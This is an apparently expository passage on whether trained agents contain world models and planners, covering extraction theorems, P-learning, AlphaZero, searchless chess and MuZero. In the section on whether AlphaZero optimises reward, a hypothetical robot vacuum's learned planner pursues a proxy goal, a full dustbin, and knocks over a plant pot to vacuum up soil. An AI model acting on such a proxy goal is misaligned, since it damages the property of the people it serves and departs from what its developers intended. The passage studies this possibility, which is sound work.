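Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states, so even a constant function qualifies. If a room stays steadiest with the window shut, a device that always keeps it shut counts as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge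 of the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer it. Li and colleagues see little direct use for the theorem in studying neural networks, since its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

One attempt to repair the good regulator theorem is *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses. The proof needs few assumptions, but the observer supplies the interpretation, and the model attributed to the regulator may be trivial.

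Wentworth's version reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. The regulator receives some information, has to store it, and only later finds out which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks vary enough that any difference in the likely state of the system matters for at least one of them, then among the regulators that perform best, the one that uses the least memory stores exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. It has to keep all of this because it doesn't yet know which parts its task will require. More recent theorems use a variety of goals in a similar way to show that an agent also has information about the effects of actions.

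### Goals of growing depth

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves its result for a simple kind of world. The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the whole state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and for a given state and action it never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so no mistake is permanent. A world model here is a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is a stricter requirement than representing the present state.

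A goal is built from sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form an ordered chain, and a goal can allow several alternative chains. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

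The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

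### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof contains a procedure for extracting the world model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose that a researcher wants to learn about a sticking door that closes itself after each attempt. A push opens it with probability 0.7, which the researcher doesn't know. The researcher offers the agent two alternatives, each involving ten pushes:

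- Start with a push, and then have the door open at most k times in the ten trials.
- Start with a knock, and then have the door open more than k times in the ten trials.

The opening push or knock only reveals which alternative the agent has chosen and does not count as one of the ten trials. The researcher repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. The chances of success come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in ten trials.

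| Threshold k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Knock |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Knock |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Push |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |

The best agent switches from knocking to pushing when k reaches 7. Richens and colleagues call the switching point k* and estimate the probability as (k* − ½) divided by the number of trials, which gives 0.65 here. With a hundred trials, the switch would come at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

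An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. At k = 7, knocking succeeds about 62 per cent as often as pushing. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must reach 80 per cent of the best possible chance of success, so it has to push. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 needs to reach only 60 per cent, so it could still knock at 7 and switch at 8, giving an estimate of 0.75.

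The researcher only needs to see the agent's first action each time, so nobody has to push the door ten times or look inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

### How accurate the extracted model must be

The theorem guarantees that the error is no larger than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate and n is the maximum goal depth. Ten trials need a depth of 21, because each trial has two sub-goals and the opening action adds one more. For the door and a failure rate of 0.2, the guaranteed error is 0.16 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. The proof of this general bound uses the slightly different estimate k*/10, which happens to be exactly right for the door. When the failure rate is small and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus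 a term in 1/n.

Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one at depth 201 has the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 21. The guarantee is less informative for rare events. If a push breaks the door once in a thousand times, the error bound at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.2 is about 0.0035. That is larger than the 0.001 probability of breakage, so an agent could treat breakage as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

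The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For example, if a push and a kick are equally likely to open a door, an agent that always pushes is choosing perfectly, whether a push works 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. Its preference for pushing therefore puts no limit on how often a push works.

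They tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem put no useful limit on the error, but the extraction still worked well on average. This suggests that it may also work on other imperfect agents. The experiment is not evidence that world models arise by accident, because the researchers had programmed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it.

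### Why values for many rewards fix one world

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents trained without an explicit model. Richens is one of the authors. Instead of an agent's choices, they use its Q-values, the estimates of future reward for each action in each state. If the agent has learned Q-values for several reward functions, labelled g, they should satisfy

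Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The bracket is the worth of arriving in s′, made up of the reward there and the discounted value of what follows. Normally the agent's training uses experience of the world to find the values. But if the values are already known, the transition probabilities are the only unknowns.

Suppose that pressing a lift button takes a robot to floor A, B or C. Under one reward function, reaching A is worth 1, B 0.5 and C 0, and the robot values pressing the button at 0.5. The lift might always go to B, or it might go to A half the time and C the other half. Both worlds give the same value, an ambiguity known as value equivalence. Now suppose that under a second reward function, B is worth 1 and the other floors 0, and the robot values pressing the button at 0.2. The lift must then go to B with probability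 0.2, and for the first value to be 0.5, it must go to A and C with probability 0.4 each.

Each new reward function adds an equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world with chance events, having as many reward functions as states is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If every action has a fixed result, a single reward function is almost always enough, because each state then has a different value. The exceptions include some ordinary rewards. If a maze has a reward only at the exit, all squares at the same distance from it have the same value, so you can't tell from the values which of those squares an action leads to. Using more policies or discount factors with a single reward function doesn't solve the problem in general.

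Their method for recovering the model, P-learning, reverses Q-learning, a standard way to learn values from experience. Q-learning adjusts the values until they agree with the world. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it agrees with them:

1. Pick a state, an action and a reward function.
2. Use the candidate model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward there to the discounted value of that state.
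4. Compare the total with the agent's Q-value for the original action, and change the model to reduce the difference.

When the model is a simple table, the method recovers the true transition probabilities if it has exact values and enough reward functions. If there are too few reward functions, the result depends partly on the initial guess.

### Policies trained inside the recovered model

The researchers first tried the method in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells. They recovered a model, trained new policies in it and tested those policies on goals that the original agent had never had. When moves always worked, one reward function gave a perfect model and perfect policies, with random noise added to the reward to avoid ties between cells. When wind sometimes turned a move sideways, four reward functions brought the policies within about 1 per cent of the best possible score. Here the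 researchers had built into the extraction method the constraint that the agent could only stay put or reach a neighbouring cell. In a version with teleporting cells, 20 reward functions brought the policies within about 0.1 per cent of the best score, although the theory guarantees success only with 68.

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, was a harder test because its states are continuous. The agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely in that model were close to optimal for three other goals: a more distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular rotation speed. The speed result is the most striking because no reward in the original training had depended on speed.

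Some of the accuracy may come from the extraction method. The network that learns the recovered model starts out predicting almost no movement, which is a good first guess for an arm that moves only a little at each step. The new policies are stronger evidence than the low error, because an arm couldn't learn to reach anything from a model in which nothing moved.

In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Policies trained in a model recovered from an agent could handle new goals, such as climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit. Letcher and colleagues also trained one agent on position goals and another on speed goals, and recovered nearly identical models from them, about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The researchers suggest that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most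 of their errors, which could come from using the same extraction method on both agents.

Across 42 network sizes in Reacher, better agents had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's score and its model's error. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the agents performed better by using a model. More accurate values would improve both the agent's score and the model that researchers recover from those values.

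### Information that the agent may never use

In these experiments, it was the researchers who extracted the model, ran it and trained new policies on the simulated experience. The Reacher agent had values for four fingertip positions but no procedure for turning them into a policy for reaching a given speed. Its network held enough information to build a simulator, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent ran one.

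The theorem of Richens and colleagues has the same limit, as they acknowledge. It proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The paper's title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*, is easy to misread on this point. An agent could look up its first action for every goal in an enormous table that somebody else had calculated. It would answer the questions about the door exactly as a planner would. The researcher would extract the same probability from both, so the procedure, like any test of behaviour alone, can't tell them apart.

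The theorem also does not guarantee a world model in the sense that Li and colleagues proposed, where a simple function can read the model from the activity of one layer. The extraction compares the agent's answers to many questions and finds the probability for the door only from the point at which those answers change. The network need not represent that probability anywhere while answering any one question.

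### How well real agents fit the assumptions

The theorems guarantee very little about a narrow agent. A chess program trained only to win has one goal and usually one reward function, and different positions often have the same value. It may well contain a detailed model of chess, but neither theorem implies that it must.

General agents such as language-model assistants come closer, since people give them long and varied instructions. But they see only part of their world, which changes over time, and some of their mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the restrictions. Its extended theorem covers agents that see only part of the state, and agents that act partly at random if their failure rate is below one half. It also needs goals that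 join only two possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas each question about the door joins 1,024. P-learning has not been extended in this way. It requires a fully observed world and an agent that learns Q-values, and nobody has tested it in very large environments.

The assumption of a single failure rate for all goals has drawn the most direct criticism. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any fixed failure rate once goals become deep enough. Small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 1 per cent worse than the best agent at each of a hundred sub-goals succeeds at all of them only about 37 per cent as often. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum depth, but it undermines the idea of getting ever more accurate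 models from ever deeper goals.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. An assistant that shops online may depend heavily on knowing what happens when it logs in, and hardly at all on what most other buttons do. If the assistant performs well on goals that isolate the login step, they can bound the error for that step alone. For steps that fail the check, they prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real world. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it checks an agent's knowledge of a world that people already understand.

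Letcher and colleagues object to the number of goals that the earlier theorem requires. By their count, a world with 20 states and 5 actions requires competence on 100,000 goals at depth 50. An agent could easily store that many answers in a table. But the theorem's full set of goals is vastly larger, because even a single sub-goal can specify any of about 10³⁰ combinations of states and actions. No network could store a separate answer for each, so the compression argument for search is much stronger for an agent with this range of goals than for one that only has to escape a maze.

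## AlphaZero: learning from search in a supplied simulator

Letcher and colleagues recovered simulators from their agents but had to run the simulators themselves. AlphaZero runs a simulator and learns from the results on its own, because people programmed it to. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero in 2017 as a single design that could learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

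*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, an adaptation of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). Both programs start from random play and learn without any human games. They search and learn in nearly the same way but differ in some details. For example, AlphaGo Zero adopts a new network only if it wins more than 55 per cent of its games against the old one, while AlphaZero updates a single network continually.

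### The rules, the network and the search

AlphaZero's programmers gave it a simulator that implements the rules of the game. The simulator lists the legal moves in a position, produces the position that follows each one, recognises the end of a game and scores the result. It is exact, so AlphaZero avoids the errors of a learned model of the game.

A neural network judges the positions. Given a position s, it computes

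(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a policy, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v is a value between −1 for an expected loss and +1 for an expected win. The network doesn't have to predict the next position, because the rules do that.

The program combines the two in a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
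2. **Expansion.** It adds this position to the tree, and the network estimates the position's value and the probabilities of the moves from it. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the exact result instead.
3. **Backup.** The program passes the value back along the path, adding a visit to each move and updating the move's average value. It reverses the sign at every step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

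The score that guides selection is

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average value of move a so far, P(s, a) is the network's probability for it, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have followed it, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

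AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move of a training game. It then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to each move's visits in the search. A move collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search looks deeper.

### A search of twelve simulations

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Suppose the network gives this capture a probability of 60 per cent, a quiet developing move 30 per cent and a retreat 10 per cent. It assigns the position after the capture a value of +0.2, but every simulation that reaches the opponent's reply returns −0.6. The developing move always returns +0.3 and the retreat −0.1.

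The table shows five of the twelve simulations. The constant c is 1.5, as in Braun's program. Untried moves start with an average value of zero, and N(s) is treated as 1 before the first simulation.

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of developing move | Score of retreat | Move followed | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Capture | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Capture | −0.6 |
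| 3 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.21 | Developing move | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 | Capture | −0.6 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Retreat | −0.1 |

The second simulation finds the reply, and the capture's average value drops from +0.2 to −0.2. The search then follows the developing move for four simulations. By the seventh, the capture has gone unvisited long enough for its score to be slightly higher again, so the search tries it once more and gets the same bad result. The next four simulations follow the developing move, and the last follows the retreat.

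| Move | Network's first guess | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 60% | 3 | 25% |
| Developing move | 30% | 8 | 67% |
| Retreat | 10% | 1 | 8% |

### How the search teaches the network

Instead of discarding the search once it has chosen a move, AlphaZero stores the shares of visits, written π, as the answer that the network should have given. At the end of the game it also stores the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

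(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the value was from the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares of visits. The third discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

In the example, the second term starts at 1.12 and would fall to 0.82 if the network learned to give 25, 67 and 8 per cent. If the network had valued the original position at +0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.81. A single result is weak evidence about a position, since a later blunder may have decided the game, but such accidents average out over millions of games.

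The next time a similar position comes up, the network will favour the developing move from the start. The search can then use its simulations to look further along that line, and may correct the network again. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's search as a policy improvement operator, meaning that it takes in the network's policy and returns a better one for the network to copy.

The network can learn to avoid the capture even if the opponent's dangerous reply occurs only in the search and never in a game that AlphaZero plays, so this is learning from simulated experience in the strict sense. The network learns its value estimates, however, from the results of games that the program did play. Dyna did something closer to the reverse, using imagined steps to update its values.

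### What learning from simulated play achieved

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, had trained for several months. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and then won a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, without losing a game. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

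Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts at Go. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was beating the program that used it. Both programs searched during play, so the difference came from what their networks had learned. This is good evidence that a program can learn more from its own searches and games than from expert examples, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the searches and the games.

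Generating simulated experience takes a lot of computing. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games and only 64 to train its networks. Braun trained a much smaller chess program in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In that time it played 3.25 million games and ran an estimated 100 billion simulations, or roughly 30,000 per game. A network that ran simulations inside its own activity would have far less computing available for them, since they would have to fit into the computation it uses for acting.

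### How much of the search the network absorbs

If the network copied the program's searches perfectly, it would play as well without a search as the program did with one. The Elo scale, which rates players by their results, can measure the difference in strength between the two. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the network's most probable move. The network alone was therefore close to AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that beat the European champion, which used search and was rated 3,144. But it was 2,130 points below the full AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, that gap gives the network alone about a one in 200,000 chance of beating the full program.

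This figure overstates how poorly the network imitated the searches it was trained on. Each search during training took about 0.4 seconds, while players in the rating tournament had five seconds per move, so the full program's searches were about twelve times as long as the ones its network had learned from.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested AlphaZero at chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), using 400 simulations, half the number it used in training. They did the same for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Braun measured a wider range of searches. The ratings come from different games and groups of opponents, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

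| Program | Network alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 5 seconds a move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Braun's program, 100 simulations | 1,658 | 2,456 | 798 |
| Braun's program, 1,000 simulations | 1,658 | 2,925 | 1,267 |
| Braun's program, 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

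The first hundred simulations give Braun's program about half the improvement it gets from a hundred thousand. Its network learned from searches of 300 to 800 simulations, but on its own it plays far below the level of a hundred-simulation search.

Some gap will remain however long training continues, because a better network also improves the search. The networks have still learned a great deal, considering that they started with random weights and no examples of good play.

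### Chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to put as much of a search as possible into one network. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in positions from ten million human games. This produced 15 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of the program about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the evaluations. To play, the network rates each legal move and chooses the best, without building a tree or simulating replies.

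The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. Against other programs its rating was 2,299, about 400 points below the Stockfish searches it had learned to imitate.

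Without search, the network can fail to finish a game it is winning. When several moves all win, it may rate them equally and switch between plans. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the player use Stockfish's top choice among the network's five best moves whenever both the network and Stockfish rated all five as almost certain to win. The strongest results for "searchless" chess therefore include a little help from Stockfish's search in positions that were already won.

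Newer networks play better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Leela's searches. It was rated 2,374 when it played its most probable move and 2,466 when it compared the values of all the positions it could reach. The network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,299 on the same scale, and it needed about 56 times as much computation as the newer network did when playing its most probable move. Much of the improvement came from a design that suits the geometry of a chessboard.

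The ratings are uncertain. *CHSM8* (2026) tested the transformers from 2024 against Stockfish and rated the largest at 2,505 and a model half its size at 2,584. It also found that ChessLFM, another recent chess network, gained about 310 points with search but took about 30 times as long per move.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) object in *Beyond Search-Imitation* to calling any of these networks grandmasters, because nobody has tested them in slow games. They gave the network of Monroe and colleagues positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9 per cent of the positions with mate in one move, 92.6 per cent with mate in three and 58.0 per cent with mate in five.

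Longer puzzles give a player more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the right first move, and the network solved 77.2 per cent of the mates in four. If the two sets of puzzles are comparable, it found the right first move in about 75 per cent of the mates in five, compared with about 99 per cent of the mates in two. The network has learned short calculations much more completely than long ones.

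Miłosz and colleagues then let the network play against itself without any search and learn from the results. The best version gained about 17 points, which suggests that some of what search provides is hard to replace by playing more games. But the network was already strong and had only 2,000 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show that learning without search is useless.

Chess networks that play well without a search program partly answer a claim by Hubinger and colleagues, who thought a plain network would plausibly need something like an internal tree search to play well. But these networks learned from programs that search, so they provide little evidence about what a network would learn without them. A network with no search in its code may also do something like a search internally, and other researchers have found signs of look-ahead within one of Leela's networks.

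### Does AlphaZero optimise its reward?

AlphaZero gets its reward from the result of the game. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, have disagreed online about whether its network and search together optimise that reward. Turner argued that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming what the agent pursues. Gwern objected that this might describe model-free agents but left out systems that plan, such as AlphaZero.

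Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies on a learned evaluator, a network that scores most of the positions where the search stops. The network may have learned to give high scores to something that went along with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Searching with it makes the system better at reaching positions that the network scores highly. Turner accepts that a search would optimise reward if it scored its final positions by the reward itself, but thinks that little of AlphaZero's strength comes from this.

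Gwern answered that a large enough search corrects the evaluator. If the search kept going, it would reach the end of every possible game, where the rules give the true result, and the evaluator's mistakes would no longer matter. On this view the network is a cache, which stores answers so that the search doesn't have to work them out again, and adding a cache doesn't change the result of a calculation. Gwern also pointed out that when Go programs with tree search are ahead, they give up territory to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

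Gwern is right about an unlimited search, but AlphaZero's is tiny by comparison. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 ways to play one move and a reply, which is more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations. There are about 10¹¹⁸ ways for each side to play 40 moves. AlphaZero looks much further along a few promising lines, but in the middle of a game it usually has to rely on the evaluator. Near the end, more of its simulations reach a checkmate or a draw, so Gwern's description fits better.

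Silver and colleagues argue that even a limited search helps because tree search averages the evaluator's judgements over many positions, so its errors tend to cancel. Errors cancel only if they vary from one position to the next. If the evaluator overrates every position with an extra pawn by 0.2, the average over such positions will also be 0.2 too high, however many the search includes.

Training corrects some of these shared errors, as Gwern also argued, because the evaluator learns from real game results. If winning pawns leads to lost games, the values it gives to those positions will fall. In positions like those from training, AlphaZero will therefore act much as if it were optimising reward, and the two views predict nearly the same moves. Their predictions differ in unfamiliar positions, where neither the search nor training has corrected the evaluator.

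The comparison with a cache is also only partly right. A cache returns the same answer as the full calculation, but AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated 2,130 Elo points lower than the network with search. A network trained on a planner's output may therefore retain only part of the planner's skill.

Turner's argument is the stronger one for a planner that arose by accident. Such a planner would search using a learned model rather than exact rules, and judge the results by a learned standard rather than by code that scores the final outcome. More searching would only bring it closer to the best plan by that standard.

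Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for clean floors but develops an internal planner that rates plans by how full they leave the dustbin, because clean floors and a full dustbin went together in training. A short search might send the robot to the dustiest room, while a longer one might lead it to knock over a plant pot and vacuum up the soil. Further training could correct this if the robot tried it and lost reward, but searching longer with the same planner would not. Its developers could therefore infer less about its plans from the reward function than we can infer about AlphaZero's from the rules of chess.

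### What people wrote, and what training would have to find

DeepMind's engineers wrote nearly everything that makes AlphaZero learn from simulation. Ordinary model-free training already includes some of these parts, because programmers commonly give an agent a policy and a value estimate, and gradient descent adjusts its weights. To learn from simulation by accident, the agent's network would have to develop its own versions of the rest.

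| Part of AlphaZero | What people supplied | What an ordinary training run would have to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The exact rules | A model of what actions do, in a form that the network can apply repeatedly |
| Policy and value | The two outputs and their place in the search | How to apply its judgement to imagined situations as well as the present one |
| Tree | A record of visits and values for every branch | Some way to keep imagined situations apart from each other and from the real one |
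| Selection rule | The formula that picks the next branch | Which possibilities are worth imagining |
| Backup rule | Averaging, with a change of sign for the opponent | How to turn imagined outcomes into a judgement about the first action |
| Policy target | The shares of visits | How to store a conclusion so that it changes later behaviour |
| Self-play loop | Code that plays, stores, trains and starts again | When to rehearse, and when to use the results |

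An accidental planner could be much simpler than this. It might imagine one line of play for each of two moves and compare them, without a search tree or a formula.

Ordinary training might also store such a planner's conclusions in its weights. If an internal search leads a network to choose the developing move over the pawn capture, and it goes on to win, gradient descent will strengthen whatever produced that move. Over many games the network might come to choose it without searching. The imagined reply would then have affected the weights even though nobody wrote a target for it. This would still be slower and less direct than AlphaZero's method, which can correct the policy in every position it searches, even in a game it goes on to lose.

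People wrote AlphaZero's learning algorithm, which is the part that works across games. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. This fits Byrnes's view that people will design the general learning method and leave the details to training.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that a system can gain a great deal by learning from simulated play, at least when its simulator is perfect and it can run billions of simulations. A system that developed this ability by accident could therefore benefit from it. But people gave AlphaZero its simulator and wrote the loop that learns from search, so its success is almost no evidence of how often a simulator would arise by accident. MuZero later replaced the supplied rules with a learned model, though people still wrote the search and the loop that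 learns from it.

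## MuZero and agents trained in imagination: learning from a learned simulator

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, keeps the tree search but has to learn its own substitute for the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it on those three board games and on 57 Atari video games, which were not designed with the kind of exact, searchable rules that AlphaZero uses.

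### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero's network has three parts:

- The **representation function** h turns recent observations, such as a Go board or the last few frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The **dynamics function** g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and computes a reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
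- The **prediction function** f computes a policy and a value from a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times. It builds its search tree out of the resulting hidden states and never produces a picture of the future board. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

Training starts from a stretch of recorded play. The program encodes the situation at the beginning, then applies g to the five actions that the agent really took, one after another. This is called unrolling the model. The training loss adds up the errors along the way:

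Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent received, z is a target for the value, and π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. Both π and the penalty on large weights come from AlphaZero's loss. In board games, z is the final result, but in Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the value after them, so imagined outcomes affect the value targets as well as the policy targets. That brings MuZero closer to Dyna than AlphaZero was.

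The loss doesn't refer to pieces, boards or pixels. Suppose a game awards ten points if a ball hits a target three steps from now. If the hidden state leaves out the ball, the reward prediction at the third step will be wrong, and gradient descent will change h and g until the hidden state tracks the ball. The colour of the background affects no reward, so training doesn't push the network to keep it. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that this leaves the agent free to make up its own version of the game's rules, in whatever form helps it plan well.

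MuZero's simulator falls between one that people supply and one that arises by accident. People decided where the simulator would fit in the system, what it would take as input and when it would run, but MuZero learned its contents during training.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Atari, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent. At Go, MuZero did as well as a search with the exact rules, even in searches of up to ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as those it had trained on. In Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations.

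A version named MuZero Reanalyze searches stored games again with its latest network, so it can change its policy without new real experience, as Dyna does between steps. With 200 million frames of play per game, it reached a median score of 731 per cent, against 431 per cent for the best model-free agent in the comparison. The agents also differed in other ways, so the repeated searches may not account for the whole gap.

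### Different worlds with the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a model can be wrong about the world and still be right for planning. Take a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value. One update computes

T v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

which is the expected reward for one step under π, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

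An example in their appendix has three states, which could be a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom. A robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a step ends in the kitchen. From the hall or the bedroom, it always goes to the kitchen next. In the kitchen it can choose routine A, which keeps it there with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes it to the hall, or routine B, which keeps it there with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes it to the hall or the bedroom.

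The hall and the bedroom have the same value because they have the same future. If the kitchen's current value is 7 and the discount is 0.9, both have a value of 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. The update for routine A is then 0.6 × (1 + 6.3) + 0.4 × (0.9 × 7.3), or about 7.01. A model in which routine A leads to the bedroom instead of the hall describes a different world but gives exactly the same number, so planning for kitchen visits would never reveal the difference.

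Now suppose the model is too simple to be exact and has to give the kitchen and bedroom equal probabilities. The table shows each model's probabilities for the kitchen, hall and bedroom, in that order.

| Model | Routine A | Routine B | Better routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A |
| Fitted to the robot's movements | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | B |
| Fitted to values | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A |

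The model fitted to values picks the right routine despite being badly wrong about where routine A leads, while the model fitted to movements is right about the hall but picks the wrong routine. Grimm and colleagues found the same advantage for models fitted to values in experiments with a grid of rooms, a ball-catching game and a balancing pole, especially when the models had little capacity.

A model fitted to values can fail when the rewards change. If somebody starts rewarding the robot for visiting the bedroom, a robot that plans with this model will choose routine A, which never goes there. Grimm and colleagues prove that each independent policy or value function added to the requirements can rule out more wrong models, until only the true one remains. Letcher and colleagues relied on the same effect when they recovered a world from an agent's values for several rewards. Training on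 a single reward does much less to rule out wrong models, whether the agent's simulator is designed or accidental.

### Accurate along familiar paths

MuZero's training aims for value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close it gets. The researchers trained 80 agents on Cart Pole (the balancing pole), a spacecraft-landing game and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

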